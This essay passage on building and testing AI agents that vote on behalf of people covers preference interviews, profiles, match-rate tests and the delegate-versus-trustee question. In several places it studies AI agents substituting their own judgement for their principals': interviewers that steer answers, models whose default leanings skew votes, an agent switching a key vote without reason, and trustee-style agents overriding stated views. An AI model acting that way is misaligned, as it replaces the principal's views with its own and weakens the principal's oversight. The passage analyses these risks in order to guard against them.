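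The agent then repeats the calculation with its new beliefs. After a yes to equal payment, another question that split the two types 90% to 20% would yield only about 0.26 bits, because the agent has less left to learn. The agent can stop asking when even the best remaining question would yield too little information to justify the principal's time.

*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this approach to language models, which can write their own questions instead of picking from a list. The difficulty is that the model has to estimate figures like 90% and 20% itself, along with the types of people there might be. If it considers only cost-minded and equity-minded principals, it may ask efficient questions and become very confident that its principal is one of the two, without ever discovering that this person objects to the charge because cameras would track every car.

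In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) avoided some of the guesswork by training their system on the answers that 3,956 people in the United States and Britain had given to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. They tested it on 848 other respondents. For each person, the system chose questions from a pool of about 130, looked up the recorded answers, and tried to predict the person's answers to eight further questions. It prioritized questions whose answers would help most with those predictions.

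The system stopped after 8.1 questions on average. By then it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's full set of answers would have given. Two questions were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, never got above 41%, probably because one scale can't describe someone who is conservative about religion and left-wing about taxes. The system did less well on a smaller American survey about science, medicine, risk and people's general beliefs about the world, where it achieved 62.5% of the improvement after asking a quarter of the available questions.

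These results make short questionnaires look promising, but the improvement being measured was modest to begin with. In a related test on the World Values Survey, using a person's own answers raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points over using somebody else's. The researchers also reused old answers instead of interviewing people, so they couldn't see whether changing the order of the questions would have changed people's answers. They also predicted survey answers, which are an imperfect guide to what people do.

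### Open interviews

All these methods limit the principal to answers someone else wrote. In an open interview, the resident can mention the cameras without being asked about them.

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model could run such an interview, using a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They told GPT-4 what it needed to find out and had it question people for five minutes. Depending on the version, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then read the transcript and predicted the person's answers to new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from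 that.

The 388 participants generally found the questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less so. GPT-4's predictions were better after questioning than after reading a paragraph in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on all three subjects, but on the ethics of stealing bread, the subject closest to politics, the groups were too small to rule out chance. Participants sometimes contradicted what they had written. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

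A much larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; later revised using Claude Opus 5.5), has since shown how much a long interview can add. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues and making up follow-up questions as it went. The participants also filled in surveys. The researchers gave Claude different parts of this material and asked it to predict participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with those answers left out of the material.

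| What Claude knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A short paragraph the person had written about themselves | 59.7% |
| Age, race, party and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Guessing the most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3%, so the self-written paragraph was almost useless, although it described people's background and personality and didn't have to mention politics. An interview did no better than a survey on average, but it gave Claude more information about work, religion and class, while a survey gave it more about attitudes.

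Few principals would need to talk for two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This suggests that an interview of under half an hour could be nearly as useful, although 24 minutes sampled from across a long conversation may contain more useful information than its first 24 minutes. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so a city paying residents at that rate would want to know how short the interview could be.

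Participants also played economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Claude predicted their choices about as well from demographic facts as from interviews and surveys combined. Interviews may capture how people describe their values better than they capture how people act when money is at stake. This matters for a representative because residents may say they want clean air and still vote against paying for it.

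*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) tries to go beyond people's descriptions of themselves by having them play role-playing games. A language model instructed to work like an anthropologist then writes a moral profile of each person, based on what they did in the game, researchers' notes and a follow-up session. This method takes a lot of work for each profile, and it assumes that people behave in the game as they would outside it.

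Other researchers measure how well models ask questions. The benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gives a simulated user hidden preferences and scores an AI assistant on how well it discovers and uses them over several turns of conversation. This is an inexpensive way to compare interviewers, but a simulated user always has a preference to find, and real residents may not.

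### Five techniques from a Stanford class

In Hall's 2026 class, 30 undergraduates each trained an agent to vote on shareholder proposals, which are questions put to a company's investors. According to Free Systems, the students invented their own methods in one afternoon. Hall had expected them to give Claude simple yes-or-no answers.

One student wrote a paragraph about the issues she cared about, including labour and inequality, and then answered about 20 questions. She noticed that the questions kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered, a fault that the information formula is designed to avoid. She corrected it without any calculations by telling the agent to ask ten rapid questions that would be hard for her, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare.

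Another student turned the interview into a structured debate. He answered only a few questions, told Claude to challenge his answers, and corrected its summaries. A debate takes little time and can show which views a person keeps after hearing an objection, but the person may also give in to a better debater. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI argues well enough for this to be a real worry. Only these two students' agents matched their principals on all ten test votes, but because just one student used each method, that is barely evidence for either.

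A third student answered just five questions, but each answer set out a general principle, the evidence the agent should look at, and the exceptions. His principle on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not ESG (environmental, social and governance) proposals, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. This method takes careful thought from the principal, and it should work well for proposals that fit one of the categories and badly for everything else. People also misstate their own rules, as the participant with the email addresses did.

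A fourth student let Claude choose all the questions and stopped after ten. He then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered. Claude replied in part that he didn't want to restrict companies but did want them to be transparent. He had never stated this principle, but he thought it was exactly right. Asking an agent to list its assumptions takes a minute and can expose a bad guess before the agent votes based on it.

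The fifth student skipped the questions. She had Claude read the Substack newsletters she followed and write several paragraphs of principles from them, modelled on the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's character. This took her very little work and could cover subjects that no interviewer would think to raise. But people also read writers they disagree with, and they reject some of the views of even their favourite writers, so the resulting profile may represent the newsletters better than the person. A reading list can also reveal things that its owner would rather keep private.

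All five students' answers went into preferences.json, a structured text file that the class's software copied into each agent's prompt. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and returned a vote with a short explanation.

Xu and colleagues store a person as 32 numbers instead. Their software converts the numbers into an adjustment to the language model's internal calculations, so the model doesn't have to read a description. On the World Values Survey, this predicted people's answers 2.6 percentage points better than putting all their earlier answers in the prompt, though there was no clear difference on the more contested questions. In free-form opinions on the smaller American survey, the model with a written profile recited the person's beliefs about the world in 78% of its texts, often drifting off the subject. They used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current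 model might use a written profile much better. A written profile also lets a resident correct a sentence about cameras, which they have no way to do when their views are stored as 32 numbers.

### Asking for reasons

A student who explains his exceptions is giving reasons as well as preferences. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed an interview to collect reasons, a method they call moral graph elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond getting dinner.

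The researchers tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider when replying to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It usually began by asking what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If they got stuck, it asked for a story about their own life or somebody they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the participant paid attention to. The participant could edit the card until they were happy with it.

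In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started from slogans like "Abortion is murder", and 89% felt the process represented them well. The cards are much more specific than single words. "Honesty" could mean admitting the limits of your evidence, choosing words that nobody will misread, or saying what you feel even when it is hard, and each of these gets its own card. Participants later judge which values are wiser than others, and the method uses these judgments to combine many people's cards.

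In the car charge example, a resident who says "get the cars out" might turn out to care about whether a child could cross the street alone. The agent could then guess that she would support lower speed limits and see little value in an exemption for electric cars. The researchers asked whether people recognised themselves in their cards, but didn't test whether the cards would predict how they voted.

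The method also discards things that a political representative needs, though discarding them may make sense when deciding how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the method as filtering out ideological slogans and preferences that have no deeper value behind them. But a resident may sincerely believe that the state should never track its citizens, and a card about feeling at ease in public would leave out the belief that the resident's agent needs to decide how to vote. Another resident may just like trams, and her agent should still vote for them.

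### How asking can create the answer

All these methods work best if the person already has a view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people don't. He examined a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that many switched sides between interviews with no obvious pattern. He concluded that they had no real opinion on these issues and were answering more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

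Non-attitudes are easy to miss. Suppose 40% of residents have a firm view on the charge and always give the same answer, while the other 60% choose between two answers at random. Half of that 60% will repeat their answer by chance, so 70% of all residents will give the same answer twice. A builder might wrongly conclude from that figure that most residents have a firm view.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, attributed much of the inconsistency to vague questions. Someone with a stable view can give different answers to a question that doesn't quite fit it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A better question will help a resident who has a view, but an agent needs some other way to act for one who doesn't. Either way, first answers are an unreliable basis for a profile. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people gave the same answers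 only 79.5% of the time.

The wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. In a classic American experiment, more people would refuse to "allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, though the effect would be the same. During the Cold War, Americans were much more willing to admit Communist reporters if an interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones. Someone who wanted people to support the car charge could ask whether drivers should pay for the pollution they cause, while an opponent could ask whether the council should charge people for driving to work.

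Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind, so the result can depend on how they are asked. In experiments in the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. Many chose the likely win but put a higher price on the unlikely one. A builder who used paired choices would conclude that these people preferred the likely win, while one who asked for prices would conclude the opposite.

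People's views can also change while an agent is learning them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one version of the experiment, an AI agent interviewed them briefly and then joined a discussion on their behalf. When they divided the budget again, their figures had changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of that change is probably noise, since few people would give identical figures twice, and some may come from learning. But an agent built from the first figures would have pursued a noticeably different budget from one built from the second.

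An AI interviewer can lead people without anyone intending it to. It chooses which subjects to raise, how to word questions and how to summarise answers, and different models will choose differently. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) treats each model as having its own preferences about what to find out next, even with the same goal and conversation so far. A resident whose interviewer kept asking about air pollution might come away believing it was her main concern.

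Hall and his colleagues noticed something like this in the class. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that felt right once they saw it written down, and at other times "it felt more like we were letting Claude do the thinking for us". Nobody can tell from the transcript whether the student who discovered that he wanted transparency recognised a view he already held or adopted one because it was well put.

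Li and colleagues compared the judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no sign that the questions had changed their answers. This is mildly reassuring, but each group had only 20 to 30 people, the topics weren't party political, and comparing group averages would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

A builder could run a stronger test by randomly assigning residents to interviewers that use different models and wording. If people from similar backgrounds got different profiles depending on their interviewer, some of the views in those profiles would be coming from the interviewers. The builder could also show residents their profiles a week later, when the conversation is no longer fresh, and ask what they would change.

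### What the profile should contain

A list of yes and no answers might be enough for an agent that only votes. Hall's team found that it wasn't enough once agents had to deal with each other, because almost none of them knew what their principals would fight for, what they would give up, or what they would never accept. A more useful profile for one resident might look like this:

| Part of the profile | Example |
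|---|---|
| Position | Supports the car charge |
| Intensity | Of 100 points, gives 60 to air quality, 30 to commuters' costs and 10 to shops |
| Acceptable trades | Would accept a six-month delay in return for more night buses |
| Limits | No cameras that track individual cars, whatever the city offers |
| Uncertainty | Charge: 90% sure, stated twice. Diesel van ban: 55% sure, inferred from other answers |

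It is hard to record accurately how strongly a voter feels about an issue. Smartvote lets voters mark a question as more important, which raises its weight from 1 to 2. The formula then squares the weighted gap, so the question counts four times as much, and these weights aren't shown beside the questions. Many voters who meant "this matters a bit more to me" may therefore have given a question much more weight than they intended. Dividing 100 points, as Anthis and colleagues' participants did with their budgets, is clearer because every point for air quality has to come from something else.

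An agent also has to use what it has recorded about how much each issue matters to a person. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with a standard formula that weights each issue by its importance to the voter. Most voters would have ended up with a party closer to their views by following the model. But the model recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. A builder who wants a resident's priorities to count predictably may do better to do the weighting in ordinary software than to leave it to the model.

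The agent has to ask about trades separately, because it can't tell whether someone would wait six months for the charge just from knowing that she cares twice as much about air as about commuters. It can offer her specific bargains and change the terms until she hesitates. For example, it could ask how long a delay she would accept in exchange for more night buses, and whether she would still accept it if the buses ran only at weekends. These questions are more tiring than yes-or-no ones, so it makes sense to save them for the few issues where bargaining is likely.

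The agent should check a resident's absolute limits before it adds up any scores, and reject any package that breaks one. Suppose she would refuse tracking cameras whatever else was offered, but the agent counts them as one more item in the total. It scores a package at +60 for air quality, +30 for commuters and +10 for shops, and takes off 50 for the cameras. The total is +50, so the agent accepts a deal that she would have refused. The agent should also ask whether she really means each limit, because people often say "never" about things they would accept in some circumstances, and an agent with a dozen absolute limits may be unable to agree to anything.

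Builders most easily lose information about uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' system tracks its uncertainty about a person and uses it to choose questions, but it then adjusts the language model using only its single best estimate. As a result, it treats a person it has little information about the same way as one it has a lot about. A written profile can go wrong in the same way if it lists a guess about diesel vans beside a firm statement about the charge without marking the difference. Each entry should therefore record the agent's confidence and the entry's source: the resident's own words, a summary she approved, or an inference she has never seen. When a vote depends on an inference, the agent can ask her about it.

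## Testing whether an AI representative votes as its principal would

The builder has to test the agent's votes as well as its profile of the resident. Even if a resident has approved every line of her profile, the agent may vote differently than she would. It has to apply the profile to proposals that the profile doesn't mention, and it may weigh two of the entries differently than she would.

In the basic test, the principal votes on a set of proposals. The builder hides those votes and trains the agent on other information about the principal. The agent then votes on the same proposals, and the tester works out the match rate:

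match rate = votes on which agent and principal agree / all votes compared

Collecting the principal's votes first prevents the agent from influencing them. The test treats those votes as the right answers, which is doubtful when the principal has no settled view. But an agent that can't match the principal's firm views is unlikely to represent the principal well on issues the principal is unsure about.

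### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

Hall's class ran this test with 30 students. The week before the students trained their agents, his team sent them ten real shareholder proposals and asked for a yes or no on each, without mentioning the test that would follow. The trained agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same proposals. Free Systems reports an average match rate of 62%, which Hall and his colleagues call "hardly impressive", though better than the 50% they would expect from chance. Two agents matched their students on all ten votes.

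An agent that flipped a coin for each vote would get all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 tries. A class of agents gives luck more opportunities. If p is the chance of one perfect score and n is the number of agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If 30 agents voted by coin flip, the chance that at least two would get perfect scores is about 1 in 2,450. Free Systems put the odds at about 1 in 4,600, which would be right for 22 agents, so perhaps the class didn't score all of them. Either way, coin flips are a poor explanation for the two perfect scores.

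But a coin flip is too weak a baseline, because an agent can beat it without any information about the student. If a student voted yes on seven of the ten proposals, an agent that always said yes would match 70% of her votes, which is above the class average of 62%. Free Systems doesn't report how often the students voted yes, so the published result doesn't show whether the agents did better or worse than this simple rule. The perfect scores are also less surprising against a stronger baseline. If every agent had a 70% chance of matching each vote, at least two of the 30 would get perfect scores about one time in five.

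Ten votes are also too few to judge a single agent. An agent with a true match rate of 74% would still score ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The class average is less certain than 300 votes would suggest, because all the students voted on the same ten proposals. If Claude Haiku happened to lean the same way as most of the class on one proposal, that alone could produce 20 matches. The students had also read the proposals before they trained their agents, and some may have discussed them during training, which would have made the test easier.

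### Beating the party line and the average answer

In politics, a natural baseline is to predict that people vote with their side. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Brazilian study, compares its fine-tuned models with this rule. The 267 participants had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates, Lula on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. The researchers trained six models on half the participants and tested them on the other half, giving the models only basic facts about each person tested, such as age, education, location and political orientation. The rule predicted that left-wing participants would choose Lula's proposals and that conservatives would choose Bolsonaro's.

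When left-wing participants compared one of Lula's proposals with one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and each of the six models was right at least 80% of the time. Across both political sides, both programmes and all six models, the models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of those choices correctly.

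The models had therefore learned something beyond party, but not necessarily anything about individual participants. Some proposals are popular with almost everyone, and a model trained on half the participants can learn which ones and predict that the other half will choose them too. To find out whether an agent can distinguish one person's preferences from another's, a tester has to compare it with a rule that predicts the most popular answer for everyone.

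Researchers seldom make this comparison. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models to stand in for people. Only six of the studies compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer for everyone. In all four public datasets that Ahn and colleagues then checked, predicting the average was more accurate than the language model's personalised predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

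The average answer is useful only as a baseline that a personal agent ought to beat. A city couldn't use it in place of AI representatives, because a new proposal has no votes to average yet. The city could estimate the average by polling a few hundred residents, but giving everyone the majority's vote would never represent a minority.

A second check is to compare each agent with people other than its principal. In one dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that the model's predictions explained 4.4% of the variation in how people's answers departed from the average. When they matched each person with somebody else's predictions, the figure fell to almost zero, so the model had learned a little about each person. Hall's class could run the same check by comparing every agent with all 30 students. If an agent matched its own student no better than it matched the others, it had learned nothing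 specific to that student from its training.

### Scoring against a person's own consistency

People don't match their own earlier answers perfectly either. Researchers often allow for this by dividing an agent's match rate by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, known as the consistency ceiling. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, it reaches 68/80, or 85%, of the ceiling.

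The best-known result in this field, from the original 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study, is also 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the share of the ceiling, and that simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70% by the same measure. News of a result like this can easily make people think the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time.

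Dividing by the ceiling makes weak agents look good. If the most common answer matches 60% of people's answers, and people repeat 80% of them, then a rule that always gives the most common answer reaches 75% of the ceiling. A stricter score measures how far the agent gets from that baseline towards the ceiling:

gap closed = (match rate − baseline) / (own consistency − baseline)

The agent that matches 68% closes (68 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 40%, of the gap. The table gives both scores for the revised version of Park and colleagues' study.

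| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Share of ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

On the stricter score, demographic facts barely helped, while an interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap. This is good evidence that AI can predict what a particular person thinks, not just what most people think. An open model that the researchers fine-tuned did even better, getting 75.2% correct, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, which a builder wouldn't have for a new proposal. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, got 72.6% correct without a language model when trained on those answers too.

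Other data are less encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, and reports that simulations built from them reached 87% of the ceiling. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this calculation, the simulations reached 89.0%, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. These scores give credit for predicting what most people would say. Ahn and colleagues then removed that credit by examining only how people's answers departed from the average. About 61% of that variation was stable, meaning that people departed from the average in the same way when they answered again about four weeks later. The simulations explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part.

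The two studies' results probably differ so much because the models were given different information. Park and colleagues' simulations drew on long conversations about people's lives and views, and on answers to related survey questions. The Twin-2K-500 profiles contained far more about personality, reasoning ability and economic choices than about politics. The Twin-2K-500 simulations also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, but that may not explain much of the difference, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on a related dataset.

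Despite its name, the consistency ceiling isn't a strict limit. Suppose a resident gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, and the opposite answer otherwise. She will repeat herself with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 80% when q is about 89%. An agent that always gave her usual answer would match about 89% of her votes, more than the 80% rate at which she agrees with herself. Agents that reach the ceiling may therefore still have room to improve.

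### When errors favour one side

Agents that serve some groups better than others can change the result of a vote. Suppose 45% of residents support the car charge and 55% oppose it. Their agents match 90% of the supporters but only 75% of the opponents, for an average of about 82%. The votes for the charge then come from 90% of the supporters and the 25% of opponents whose agents got it wrong:

(0.45 × 0.90) + (0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 0.54

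The charge passes with 54% of the vote, although most residents are against it.

The Brazilian models had an imbalance of this kind. All six predicted the choices of left-wing participants more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better with university graduates than with everyone else. This was true even after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Peng, Gui and colleagues found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) that simulations of the Twin-2K-500 participants were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The advantage for moderates may be partly because a simulation that stays close to the average answer will do best with people whose own answers are close to the average.

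Better profiles seem to narrow some of the gaps in accuracy between groups. With only demographic facts, Park and colleagues' simulations were 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. Replacing those facts with interviews and surveys cut the difference to 5.2 points, and the groups differed by the same amount in how consistently they repeated their own answers. The difference by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. But the difference by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, so a builder can't assume that a longer interview will be fairer to everyone.

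Demographic facts are a particularly poor basis for representing groups. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 fictional Korean profiles to recent AI models and compared their answers on eight policy questions with national surveys. In 110 comparisons where one group of real Koreans favoured a policy more than another, the answers from the main model, GPT-6 Sol, put the two groups in the right order 49 times and the wrong order 51 times. Its simulated people were also far too alike. Given the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, while two real people did so at most 8% of the time. Using real people's records didn't fully solve the problem. Agents built from the records of 498 respondents to a 2017 poll about two nuclear reactors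 still failed to reproduce the range of opinion that the real panel started with.

When an agent lacks information about its principal, its errors may follow the model's own leanings. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied simulated American voters in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They first asked four models how they would vote on each policy with no voter to represent, and the models' default answers on contested policies tended to be liberal. When the models then predicted the simulated voters' choices, 57% to 65% of the predictions matched the default, depending on the model. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many voters may share the model's opinion. With real principals, a tester could count how many of an agent's wrong votes matched the model's default answer.

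Park and colleagues' results suggest that a good profile can overcome these defaults. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75% of the time. Simulations built from an interview and survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

### New issues and important votes

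A match rate measured on familiar issues may not hold for new ones. Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy and the news. Simulations given each person's answers to all 500-odd earlier questions scored 74.8 out of 100 for accuracy. The same model scored 74.6 with 14 demographic facts and 73.4 with no personal information. The simulations with full answers were better at predicting how people differed from each other, but the average correlation between simulated and real answers was still only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

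Fine-tuning can make this problem worse by teaching a model about the questions in its training data. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones, where an ordinary model without that training explained 1.8%. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that an investor's agent fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals might fail on executive pay.

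It is unclear whether politics is easier or harder to predict than other subjects. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations on political questions. But in the original Twin-2K-500 data, Ahn and colleagues found that the simulations predicted who would support particular policies much better than they predicted answers to other questions. Simulations may do well when a question asks directly about a policy and the profile includes the person's party and ideology, and badly on political questions that don't follow party lines. Opinion on the car charge could follow party lines in some cities and not in others.

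Long interviews also leave many questions unanswered. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had little to use except what similar people tend to think. A sound test therefore has to cover whole topics that were left out of the agent's training. If the agent has already learned the resident's views on bus lanes, testing it on cycle lanes will show little about how it would vote on school closures.

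The average also counts every vote equally, while principals care about some far more than others. In a later exercise where the class's agents could trade votes, one student watched hers switch sides on the proposal she cared about most, for no clear reason. A tester can account for importance by asking the principal to divide 100 points among the votes. If wₖ is the number of points for vote k, and mₖ is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, then

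weighted match rate = Σ wₖmₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose a resident gives the car charge 55 points and nine minor votes 5 points each. An agent that gets only the charge wrong has a match rate of 90% but a weighted match rate of 45%. Another agent that gets the charge right but five minor votes wrong has a match rate of 50% and a weighted match rate of 75%. The resident would have good reason to prefer the second agent.

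### A test that a builder should have to pass

Before residents hand over their votes, the builder's agents should pass a test that someone else runs, so that the builder never sees the answers. For shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues propose collecting investors' real votes on existing proposals and checking whether a model can predict them. Shareholder meetings provide plenty of proposals, but few small investors take part. Only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard that let them choose a voting policy, so a tester would probably have to pay people to vote.

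For the city, the tester might recruit 500 residents, including enough people from each large group to compare the groups. Each resident would vote on 40 recent council proposals, divide 100 points among them by importance, and vote again two weeks later. The builder would train the agents without learning which proposals were in the test, and at least ten of the 40 would come from topics left out of the training. The tester would then compare the agents with several impersonal rules: always voting yes, always voting no, following the resident's party, following the majority of other residents, and having the same model vote based only on demographic facts.

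| Check | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| All votes | Agents close at least half the gap between the best impersonal rule and residents' own consistency |
| New topics | Agents beat every impersonal rule |
| Swapped agents | Agents match their principals clearly more often than they match strangers with similar demographics |
| Groups | Agents close at least a third of the gap for every large group, and their errors don't favour one side |
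| Important votes | The weighted match rate is at least as high as the ordinary one |
| Absolute limits | Agents break none in 299 votes that test them |
| Wording | Agents take the same position at least 95% of the time when the tester reverses the question or the order of the options |
| Confidence | When agents say they are 90% sure, about 90% of their votes match |

The pass marks are a matter of judgement. Closing half the gap is demanding but realistic. In Park and colleagues' study, the model given only demographic facts did slightly better than always choosing the most common answer. Measured from that higher baseline, interviews alone closed 47% of the gap, and interviews and surveys together closed 65%, though on survey questions rather than votes. The standard for absolute limits is stricter because residents have said they would never accept a breach. If agents broke limits 1%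 of the time, the chance of seeing no breach in 299 independent votes would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so a tester who saw none could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

The wording check matters because small changes can alter a model's vote. Gudiño-Rosero reports that in some cases the Brazilian models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues gave their models two opposite versions of each policy, such as making sex education mandatory or leaving it to parents. An agent that votes for both is responding to the wording rather than to its principal's views.

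An agent that can judge its own confidence can also return difficult votes to its principal. Suppose it returns eight of the 40 votes and matches her on 30 of the other 32. Its match rate on the votes it casts is 94%, but she has to decide a fifth of the 40 herself. The tester should report both figures, because an agent could get a high match rate by returning every difficult vote.

Passing would show that the builder's method works for most people, but it wouldn't prove that any one resident's agent was reliable. With only 40 votes, a match rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Each resident would need to keep checking, for example by voting on two proposals a month before seeing what her agent chose. That would give her 24 more comparisons a year and might help her notice if the agent got worse after an update to its model.

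## When a person has no settled view

A match rate is meaningless when the principal has no view. Most people have never thought about most of the proposals a council votes on, so the answers they give are often non-attitudes. Free Systems reports that when Hall's class considered shareholder proposals, they weren't sure what they thought on many issues. It concludes that an agent then has to interpret people's values "without quietly replacing them with its own".

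### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as the principal says, and a trustee, who votes as they judge best for the principal. A match rate measures how well an agent acts as a delegate.

The classic case for trustees comes from Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other new member had told voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke replied that a representative owes voters his judgement as well as his hard work, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He argued that making laws takes reasoning, though he granted that the voters' will should prevail if government were only a matter of will. Voters who issue instructions, he said, decide before the debate, perhaps 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments.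 He added that Parliament served the whole nation and was not a congress of ambassadors from rival interests, so a member should oppose his own city if its wishes would harm everyone else.

Much of this doesn't carry over to AI representatives. An agent can send its principal both sides of an argument in seconds, so distance is no reason not to consult her. It also acts for one person while other people have agents of their own, which makes it the kind of ambassador that Burke said a member of Parliament was not. But Burke's central point still holds. Someone who has studied a proposal may know better than the principal whether it would serve her.

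The standard reply is that voters need some protection against a trustee who judges badly or serves himself. James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Burke's voters had the next election as their protection. The introduction to one edition of Burke's speech suggests that he was probably right on the issues where he defied his constituents, but that he had made them too unhappy to win in 1780, and he withdrew. The voters could dismiss Burke without proving him wrong, but they couldn't keep him out of Parliament, because his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat.

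A resident can dismiss an AI trustee at any time, but she first has to notice that something is wrong. Burke explained his votes in public, and opponents attacked them. An agent that casts hundreds of votes a year for one person may have no critics.

### An experiment with simulated voters

Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when language models switch from delegate to trustee. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on behalf of these people. Ten of the issues were contested, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. On another five, the researchers judged that experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and childhood vaccination.

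As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would each be for the person, from 0 to 100. In one version, a model gave separate scores for the short term and the long term, and ordinary software combined them:

U = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

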